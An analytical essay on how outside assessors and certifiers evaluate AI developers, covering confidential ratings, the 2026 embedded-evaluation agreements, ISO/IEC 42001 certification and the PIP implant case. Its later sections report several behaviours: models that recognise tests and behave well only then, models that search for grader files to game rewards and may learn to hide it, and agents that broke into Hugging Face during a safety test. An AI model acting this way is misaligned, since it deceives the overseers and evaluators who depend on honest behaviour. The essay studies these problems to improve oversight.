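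*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as model owners do. If a developer sees the questions before a test, it can train the model on them, and the score then means little. The paper explores using cryptography and special hardware to protect both sides' secrets. These methods should suit tests with fixed questions better than investigations that involve reading a company's internal discussions.

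### How secrecy empties an approval

The strict certifier passes 95% of conforming developers and 10% of failing ones, so a published refusal should cut an outsider's confidence that a developer conforms from 80% to about 18%. If refusals are secret and only half of all developers apply, the outsider can't tell a refusal from a decision not to apply. A missing certificate should then lower that confidence only to about 69%, so secrecy protects most of a failing developer's reputation.

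Hidden limits on access weaken approvals as evidence. Suppose a failing developer has one serious fault, which is equally likely to be in any of ten areas of its work, and the assessor sees only three of them. The developer will pass about 70% of the time, so an approval should raise an outsider's confidence from 80% to 85%, instead of the 97% that full access would justify. An outsider who doesn't know that seven areas were left out will still be 97% confident. If the developer knows where its fault is and chooses which areas to show, an approval shouldn't raise the outsider's confidence at all.

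When redactions remove the evidence for a report's conclusion, other experts can't look for mistakes, and readers have to rely on the assessor's reputation.

### The nuclear industry's confidential ratings

The best case for secrecy comes from American nuclear power. In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the country's utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities. The team watches operators work, reads records and interviews staff. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5, and publishes neither the grade nor the report.

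Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why these secret grades mattered. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the industry's chief executives and showed them every company's results by name. Executives whose plants had done badly had to face colleagues with good reason to be angry, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Federal law gives those colleagues a financial reason too. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute, up to well over $100 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer for plant damage requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

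INPO has a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC stations its own inspectors at every plant, publishes their findings and can order a reactor to shut down. Its staff can also read INPO's reports. Rees concluded that INPO's peer pressure depended on the regulator's power. At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's board to act, and the chairman and president left in 1988.

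In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), an American federal appeals court accepted the argument that confidentiality encourages candour. It let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refuse a campaign group's request for reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily, and might have stopped if the NRC had to release them.

American reactors did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year in the 2000s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the NRC also became stricter over that period and operators gained experience. INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant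 for years without noticing the damage. Anyone could later read the NRC's inspection reports and see what its inspectors had missed, but INPO kept its reports secret.

INPO's grades were meant to make plants safer, not to reassure the public, which relied on the NRC for information. People who never hear a plant's grade can't use it to update their estimate of how safe the plant is.

AI developers have only some of what made this work. They share a reputation to some extent, as the Hugging Face break-in damaged trust in the whole industry. But no law makes Anthropic pay for an accident at OpenAI. AI developers also compete for the same customers and staff, while most American utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies and lost nothing by helping each other. A chief executive who learned of a rival's poor grade would be tempted to use it against that rival. The US commission on the Deepwater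 Horizon oil spill (2011) saw a similar difficulty when it recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling, because oil companies guard their technology from each other.

Developers can buy insurance for AI risks, but they don't have to, and they can get it without belonging to a safety body. The European Commission is the closest equivalent to the NRC because it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine them, though it has no inspectors stationed in their offices. The American testing centre lacks the powers and staff to fill that role. If AI assessors worked in secret as INPO does, most of the public would have nobody else to rely on.

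### The terms of the 2026 embedded evaluations

Developers have so far promised more openness than INPO offers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. The table compares the two arrangements whose public terms are most detailed, Anthropic's with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo. The METR terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The Apollo terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

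| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Material relevant to four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information it can't technically share, security risks and intellectual property, but nothing merely because it is unfavourable |
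| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the withheld categories | Only employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but no finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Right to describe limits | METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess |

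Most of these clauses are more useful to outsiders in METR's agreement with Anthropic than in Apollo's agreement. METR's agreement lists a few exceptions, and METR can see everything else that a risk assessor at Anthropic can. To see a document, Apollo has to show that it bears on one of the agreed claims, such as that training did not give models a reason to undermine their developers' control. An assessor who works from a list of claims is less likely to come across a problem that nobody thought to include.

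Anthropic withholds its model architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture, after internal approval, when an assessment needs it. METR has accepted binding agreements in return, and even its researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. METR already had some experience handling confidential information, and METR (2026) describes a policy that sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation.

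Anthropic sorts its external evaluators into three tiers with different rights, and METR is the only one in the highest. Those in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without Anthropic's approval. The lowest tier includes SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic defends this as a probationary period and says it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after the review. Until then, outsiders should treat a favourable SecureBio report as weaker evidence than a favourable METR one, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable report from SecureBio.

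The terms at OpenAI also vary. METR will study misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and he thinks Goodfire's task looks a lot like contract work. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but neither ITPro nor Mother Jones reports whether OpenAI pays the other three.

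Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for three days. If Apollo can confirm this from the logs, it doesn't need OpenAI's attestation. If Apollo can't get the logs and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

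OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting an attestation rule, because a casual remark may be wrong, and accountants also look for evidence to support what managers tell them. But the rule gives the company being assessed a say over which testimony counts. It also does little to encourage candour. NASA publishes what people said without revealing who said it, whereas an attestation rule can keep the statement itself hidden and requires somebody to take it to the employer.

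### What the companies pledged in September

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". Both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators' embedded teams at work.

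Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, and that it kept the right to approve only reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. The terms both companies later announced broadly match these replies, so the negotiations seem to have moved in the evaluators' favour.

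But OpenAI's terms for access fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of an assessor's team. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

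OpenAI answers that it expects to deepen the arrangement after this first phase, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Some of its caution is reasonable, because internal messages contain legal advice, personal matters and plans unrelated to safety. But Anthropic has similar secrets and rivals, and it let METR's staff talk to its employees much as colleagues do, which makes it hard to believe that OpenAI needs all of its restrictions. Mowshowitz sensibly welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but says they don't meet Altman's commitment.

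A dispute over the scope of Apollo's work began within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

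Outsiders can't settle who is right, but they benefit from having heard the complaint. Apollo had insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without it, OpenAI might have been able to treat the narrowing as confidential. The public could then have read a clean report in the spring and assumed it covered everything announced in November.

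### The OpenAI dismissals

An assessor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records for that investigation.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for that outside investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI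 accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three said the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that an investigation had confirmed the violations and that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter and would continue to bring in outside evaluators. Six weeks later it signed a new agreement with METR, so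 Korbak's fear that it would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back has not come true so far.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers can't prove what its managers were thinking. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and privacy or employment law may limit what it can say about them. But whoever is right, outside assessment suffers, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong will be cautious and tell evaluators less.

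Clear written rules on what staff may tell an assessor would reduce this fear, as would legal protection. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain safety employees who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company about serious dangers. It doesn't protect them for telling an outside evaluator.

### METR's redacted reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide a longer record of how an assessor can handle confidential information. For a 2025 review, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark everywhere this non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, so that readers could see where they had to take METR's word.

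In 2026 METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, explained the differences in an appendix and told readers to prefer the original. In the original review, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. If METR had published only a review of the corrected text, readers would not have known how weak the first version was. METR (2026) also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and again explained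 how its reviews differed.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave certain non-public evidence out of its report. Readers therefore know the evidence exists but have no independent opinion on whether Anthropic should have included it.

Redaction had a larger effect on a METR report published in November. Using interviews and about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR called its access to the data unprecedented, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

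Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The second argument has force, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same details would help its competitors. Readers can't tell from a redaction which of the two reasons led to it.

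### Partial remedies

The easiest remedy is to publish the terms of engagement before the work starts. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for the whole industry, partly so that companies can't shop for an accommodating auditor. OpenAI has already shared some of the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers. If the full text of its agreement with Apollo were public, readers could check whether the two sides had agreed on "one part of one model's training". Readers would also see any clauses that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, like one in a contract that Reuters saw.

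SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they must publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. An assessor's report could follow the same rule. METR's right to say whether it found a redaction justified goes further, because it gives readers the opinion of someone who has read the missing passage.

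Neither remedy helps much if the developer refuses to show the assessor something important. In financial auditing, under the international standard ISA 705, an auditor who can't get enough evidence first asks the client to lift any restriction it has imposed. If the client refuses and the gap could hide a material error, the auditor must at least qualify the opinion. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor must decline to give an opinion (a "disclaimer") or resign, as in other assurance engagements. ISA 580 also requires a disclaimer when managers won't confirm in writing that they have given the auditor all the relevant information. By contrast, when OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo may say so but doesn't have to withhold its conclusion.

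These rules stop a client from getting a clean opinion by hiding evidence, but they don't assume that the hidden evidence is bad. By contrast, if a party withholds or destroys evidence it should have produced, a court may conclude that the evidence would have hurt that party's case (an "adverse inference").

An outsider can do the same, but how far to go depends on how often an honest developer would refuse. Suppose 20% of conforming developers and 60% of failing ones would refuse to let an assessor interview staff in private. An outsider who was 80% confident that a developer conforms should then drop to about 57% after a refusal. If 90% of both groups would refuse to show their model architecture, that refusal should not change the outsider's confidence. Anthropic's exclusion of architecture is therefore less worrying than OpenAI's control over which employees Apollo may meet.

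Ordinary readers can't be relied on to treat missing information as a bad sign. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which one player could disclose a score or stay silent. The other players were not sceptical enough about silence, and players with low scores exploited this by hiding them. An assessor should therefore state in the first lines of a report what the company refused to show and whether the refusal prevented a conclusion.

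A developer can also give the full report to someone with the power to act on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the unredacted one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change. Their ratings are secret, and federal rules forbid the bank to reveal them. METR can publish its findings but can't order Anthropic to do anything. A regulator that received METR's unredacted reports could also judge whether the redactions were honest, if it had staff who understood them.

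Public registers can disclose refusals that would otherwise stay secret. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to record the certificates they refuse, suspend or withdraw in a public database. They must also tell each other when a manufacturer withdraws an application before a decision, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to try one body after another unnoticed until one approves. The database took a long time to build, and its use only started to become compulsory in May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to report refused and withdrawn certificates to one another and to the authority that supervises them, but gives the public no right to this information. A hospital might therefore never learn that a notified body had refused to certify an AI system.

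## Scope: what is examined and how long the finding holds

A true finding can mislead people who take it to cover more than the assessor examined. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor may be right about one model or procedure, but others then treat the finding as a measure of the whole company's risk. Full access to a developer's records doesn't prevent this mistake, because the assessor still examines only what is within the agreed scope. The finding may also no longer hold once the developer changes its models, which it can do the day after the assessor leaves.

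### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor looks for

ISO/IEC 42001 has seven clauses of requirements. BSI's *AI governance and assurance webinar* (2026) arranges them as a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting. A company must put senior managers in charge of its AI management system, assess the risks of its AI and plan how to reduce them. It must then carry out the plans, audit itself and correct what went wrong. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society.

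According to Nexurion's compliance guide *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, an annex to the standard adds 38 controls under nine objectives. One control covers recording where data came from. Another requires the company to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems, and by what criteria. The company writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it applies and justifies any it leaves out. For example, a firm that only resells another company's model could reasonably exclude the controls on preparing training data. A certifier can reject a poor justification, but the company may base an exclusion on its own risk assessment. A company that underestimates a risk can therefore give a coherent reason for leaving out the control that would have reduced it.

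The company also proposes the scope, meaning the departments, sites and AI systems that the management system covers. Starting with one department is a sensible way to learn, and a narrow scope is honest if the certificate states it. But a developer could include the team that sells its chatbot and leave out the laboratory that trains the next model.

Once the scope is settled, the audit has two stages. In the first, the certifier checks the design of the management system, including the company's inventory of AI systems and its impact assessments (Linford & Company, *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*). In the second, auditors sample evidence that staff follow the system. Under ISO's general rules for certifiers, a certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. An AI incident or a change of scope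 can also lead to a special audit, according to shashankvaidya99's online guide *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026).

None of these steps involves a limit on how dangerous a model may be. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* acknowledges that the standard doesn't require specific AI controls. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) likewise describes requirements for processes, with controls that can be selected, and contrasts them with the AI Act's duty to verify and validate the design of each high-risk system.

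Suppose one developer withholds any model that helps with a dangerous laboratory procedure in more than 5 of 100 attempts, and another sets its limit at 50. If both document their criteria, assess the risk and follow their procedures, an auditor could certify both. If each then releases a model that helps in 12 of 100 attempts, the auditor would have grounds to object only to the stricter developer, because it broke its own rule.

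A general standard could hardly do otherwise, since it has to suit both a bank with a customer-service chatbot and a frontier developer. The American research on workplace safety certificates also gives some reason to think that management systems can reduce harm. But even a certificate from a strict certifier may add little to an outsider's confidence in the model itself. Suppose 70% of developers with good procedures release a safe model, and 50% of developers with poor ones do. An outsider who is 80% confident that a developer's procedures are good should be 66% confident that its model is safe. A certificate that raises the first figure to 97% should raise the second only to 69%.

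### What the developers' certificates cover

CEPA, a Washington think tank, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of the certificate, which it calls "AI's first global trust mark". The certificates differ in what they cover, but with so many leading developers certified, a customer choosing between them learns little from knowing only that one is certified.

AWS's original certificate covered four named services. Google Cloud lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, all available to customers, and does not mention unreleased models. OpenAI's stated coverage is the broadest and includes its consumer and business AI products and models, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*. Covering "models" means that OpenAI's management procedures extend to them, not that an auditor tested each one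 and found it safe.

Anthropic describes what Schellman certified only as "our AI management system". A customer who wants to know the exact scope has to read the certificate, which Anthropic makes available on its Trust Center. Few people who rely on the certification indirectly are likely to do so.

### Certificates for products

On 14 October 2026 BSI launched three schemes that examine particular AI products instead of the organisation behind them. The table summarises Biometric Update's report, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

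| Scheme | What BSI examines | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric AI | Technical documents, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets | Preparation for the AI Act's compulsory assessment, until BSI becomes a notified body |
| Performance of language-model applications | Correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and quality of summaries | An independent evaluation of results, strengths and areas for improvement |
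| AI risk management | How well a company identifies, controls and manages the risks of one product, model or system | A certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust |

A hospital that wants to buy a summarising tool would probably learn more from the performance test than from the supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. BSI tests the finished application, including the supplier's data, instructions and safeguards, not just the underlying model. But the listed measures concern how well the tool does its job, so a government couldn't use them to determine whether someone could plan a cyberattack with the same model.

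BSI's risk-management scheme examines a single product, but like ISO/IEC 42001, it assesses how well the company manages risk, not how much risk remains. BSI based the scheme on the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST and on the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. Both are guidance, so BSI has to decide what counts as a pass.

BSI is accredited to assess biometric systems, but it cannot issue the certificate that the AI Act requires until it is designated as a notified body. Providers have until December 2027 to comply. In the meantime, a customer could easily mistake a successful pilot assessment for legal approval.

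The Israeli facial-recognition company Corsight holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management system, and BSI also tested its software on controlled datasets, looked for bias and checked how well it handled poor data, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*. The test results would be much more useful to a police force than the certificate, though the force's cameras and lighting may differ from the test conditions.

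BSI cites a FocalData survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. BSI's own research found that only 28% knew what data their companies used to train or run their AI models. Managers who don't know what data their AI models use are unlikely to notice that an approval covers the wrong thing.

### The PIP breast implants

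Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, had a certified quality system but made unsafe breast implants, and the case became a criminal matter. Its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file, which specified a silicone gel made by the American company Nusil, and issued a design certificate in March 2004.

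From October 2002, PIP had been filling many of its implants with an unapproved gel. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010. About 30,000 Frenchwomen had received the implants, and Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reported that more than 18,000 had since had theirs removed. TÜV's approval had allowed the implants to carry the European mark, which opened markets in more than 60 countries, according to the Spanish news agency EFE.

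TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing the visit in advance, and never ordered an inspection of the implants, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone. A German appeal court had rejected her claim, partly because it considered announced visits sufficient when nothing seemed suspicious.

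The EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. It did have to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate could remain in force. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients can claim damages (press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15*, 2017).

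Under this reading of the law, a notified body could certify an implant maker for years without opening an implant, as long as nothing looked wrong. The dispute was then about whether anything had looked wrong.

French courts took a decade to agree on whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, quashed that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, as Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. In 2021 the appeal courts in Aix and Paris both found against TÜV. The Aix ruling came in a separate case with more than 8,500 other parties.

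On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties. Its reasoning in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) depends on a simple comparison of PIP's gel purchases with its implant production. PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, but made about 20,000 implants that year that should have contained it. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computer records, but it didn't falsify the figures for Nusil gel. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department in November 2004 and at later audits. Employees hid the unapproved gel only when they heard that an audit was coming, so an unannounced visit would have exposed it, as would asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

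TÜV argued in its defence that auditors work by sampling, and that comparing gel purchases with implants made would have meant separating one product from many others and allowing for old stock and cancelled orders. It also argued that about 0.04% of PIP's implants had ruptured between 2002 and 2007, a rate similar to that of other makers' implants, and that the rate rose only at the end of 2009. The rupture figures may explain why patients' injuries made nobody suspicious. The defence is less convincing about the purchasing records, because even a rough comparison would have shown that PIP had bought none of the gel needed to fill 20,000 implants.

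A second ruling on the same day, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), criticised auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary for playing down large and repeated departures from the approved system, including in sterilisation. The auditors had recommended keeping the certificate and had grown closer to the manufacturer. The court also quashed parts of both appeal judgments because each was inconsistent about dates. The Aix court, for example, had held TÜV responsible for certification since April 2001, more than a year before the fraud began.

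*Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports further rulings on the certifier's liability in 2024. In January 2026 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women final compensation of €6,000 to €47,000 each. *Implants mammaires, le certificateur TUV reconnu coupable par la cour d'appel* (Le Quotidien du Médecin, 2021) reports that TÜV's lawyer argued in 2021 that holding it liable contradicted the EU court's judgment and a ruling from Versailles. But the EU court had made the duty depend on warning signs, and the French judges found such signs. EU law has since made unannounced audits of device makers compulsory.

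TÜV's legal duty was narrow, but anyone who compared two numbers in the paperwork could have exposed the fraud without testing products. An AI auditor could similarly compare the computing power a developer has used with the training runs it has declared. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting. They consider it technically difficult, and expect auditors at the lower levels of assurance to take the developer's figures on trust.

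### From the test to real use

An AI model's behaviour depends on the instructions, tools and users around it, so testing one is less conclusive than cutting open a PIP implant in a laboratory, which could have settled what the implant contained. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it is "very difficult" to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a single model to a full system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation.

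Safe components can also make an unsafe system. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a harmful request in one chat but helps with it in another, or after someone connects it to software that chains many actions together. Conversely, good safeguards can make a worrying model fairly safe to use. An assessor who tests only the model could therefore overestimate or underestimate the system's risk.

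Evaluators often have too little time to explore these combinations. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing the Astra model before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, and then received only four. The evaluators' own AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Four days of testing will probably miss a dangerous ability that takes three weeks to discover, however honest the report is.

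Tests can still provide evidence on particular questions. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't pursuing some long-term goal beyond it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, considers evaluation results some of the industry's best evidence on safety. A reader can accept both views and still doubt a general approval, because evidence about one kind of behaviour in today's models doesn't establish that a developer's next product is safe.

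### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an implant, a model might behave differently because it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for* (2025) points out that all evaluation assumes behaviour in a test is informative about behaviour in use. The paper reproduces a case, found by Apollo, in which Claude 3.7 correctly recognised that it was in a test and decided against misbehaving. Researchers could see this in the model's written reasoning, but future models might realise that somebody is reading theirs.

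Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested evaluation awareness. Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, gave rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Such figures depend on the tests used, and recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. But Hobbhahn also reported that models misbehaved covertly more often when signs of awareness were removed and less often when they were added. Because the researchers changed the awareness themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation that awareness affects behaviour.

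The formula for updating on an approval shows how much this could matter. Suppose a strict assessor passes 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones when the models don't recognise the test. If an unsafe model recognises the test half the time, and always behaves well when it does, its chance of passing rises to 55%. An outsider who was 80% confident that a model was safe should then be about 87% confident after an approval, instead of 97%. If an unsafe model recognises the test a fifth of the time, the outsider should be about 93% confident.

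Models are also getting better at telling tests from real use. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement, quoted by NPR, that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. O'Brien says in *Evaluation Awareness* that OpenAI, Apollo and Anthropic have all shown that frontier models can make this distinction very reliably.

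Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Apollo, which does this kind of work, would benefit from such a requirement, but the argument doesn't depend on that. An assessor who sees only a model's answers can't distinguish a safe model from one that is behaving well for the test, and examining the internals gives some chance of doing so. O'Brien also wants developers to keep models' reasoning readable and to strengthen safeguards after release, which would help if a test had given the wrong result.

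### Harm before there is a finished product

Certifiers of ordinary products can usually wait for the final design, because a product such as a medical implant doesn't harm patients before it is used. AI agents can do harm during training or testing. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a safety test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so an approval of the finished model, however strict, would have come too late to prevent the break-in. To prevent such an incident, an assessor would have to examine, before the test began, how the developer isolates its test systems, monitors its agents and stops them.

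Testing the finished model may also fail to reveal how a fault arose. Hobbhahn describes models that reasoned during training about what the grader would reward and searched for files with names like "grader.py". A developer that notices this can train the model until it no longer does it. An outsider who tests the final version may then see no cheating, either because the training removed the habit or because the model learned to hide it. Records from the training run might help show which happened.

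Apollo Research wants outsiders to review training runs. The reviewers' reports can give their conclusions without revealing the sensitive details behind them. Apollo concedes that developers know much more about their own runs than any outsider could. But it argues that finding out how a model comes to scheme against its developers takes different skills from building the model, and that an outside organisation could develop those skills by working with several developers. This depends on outside review becoming normal across the industry. If only one developer allows it, the assessor can't compare that developer's records with any others.

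Internal use makes the same problem larger. A developer keeps many versions of a model, including research models and staff tools that have wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the best-behaved or most visible system and misses a riskier one. Good safeguards on the public product also don't help if someone steals the model and runs it without them. Thieves have already taken intellectual property related to AI research from at least two frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions.

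### How updates outdate a finding

Even if an assessor examined the right system, the findings may be out of date, because developers change the instructions, filters and tools around a model without replacing the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists fine-tuning for a specialist field, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once) and new tools such as web search among the changes that may call for new tests. An old model may also become more dangerous without any change by its developer, for example if another firm releases better software for turning models into agents.

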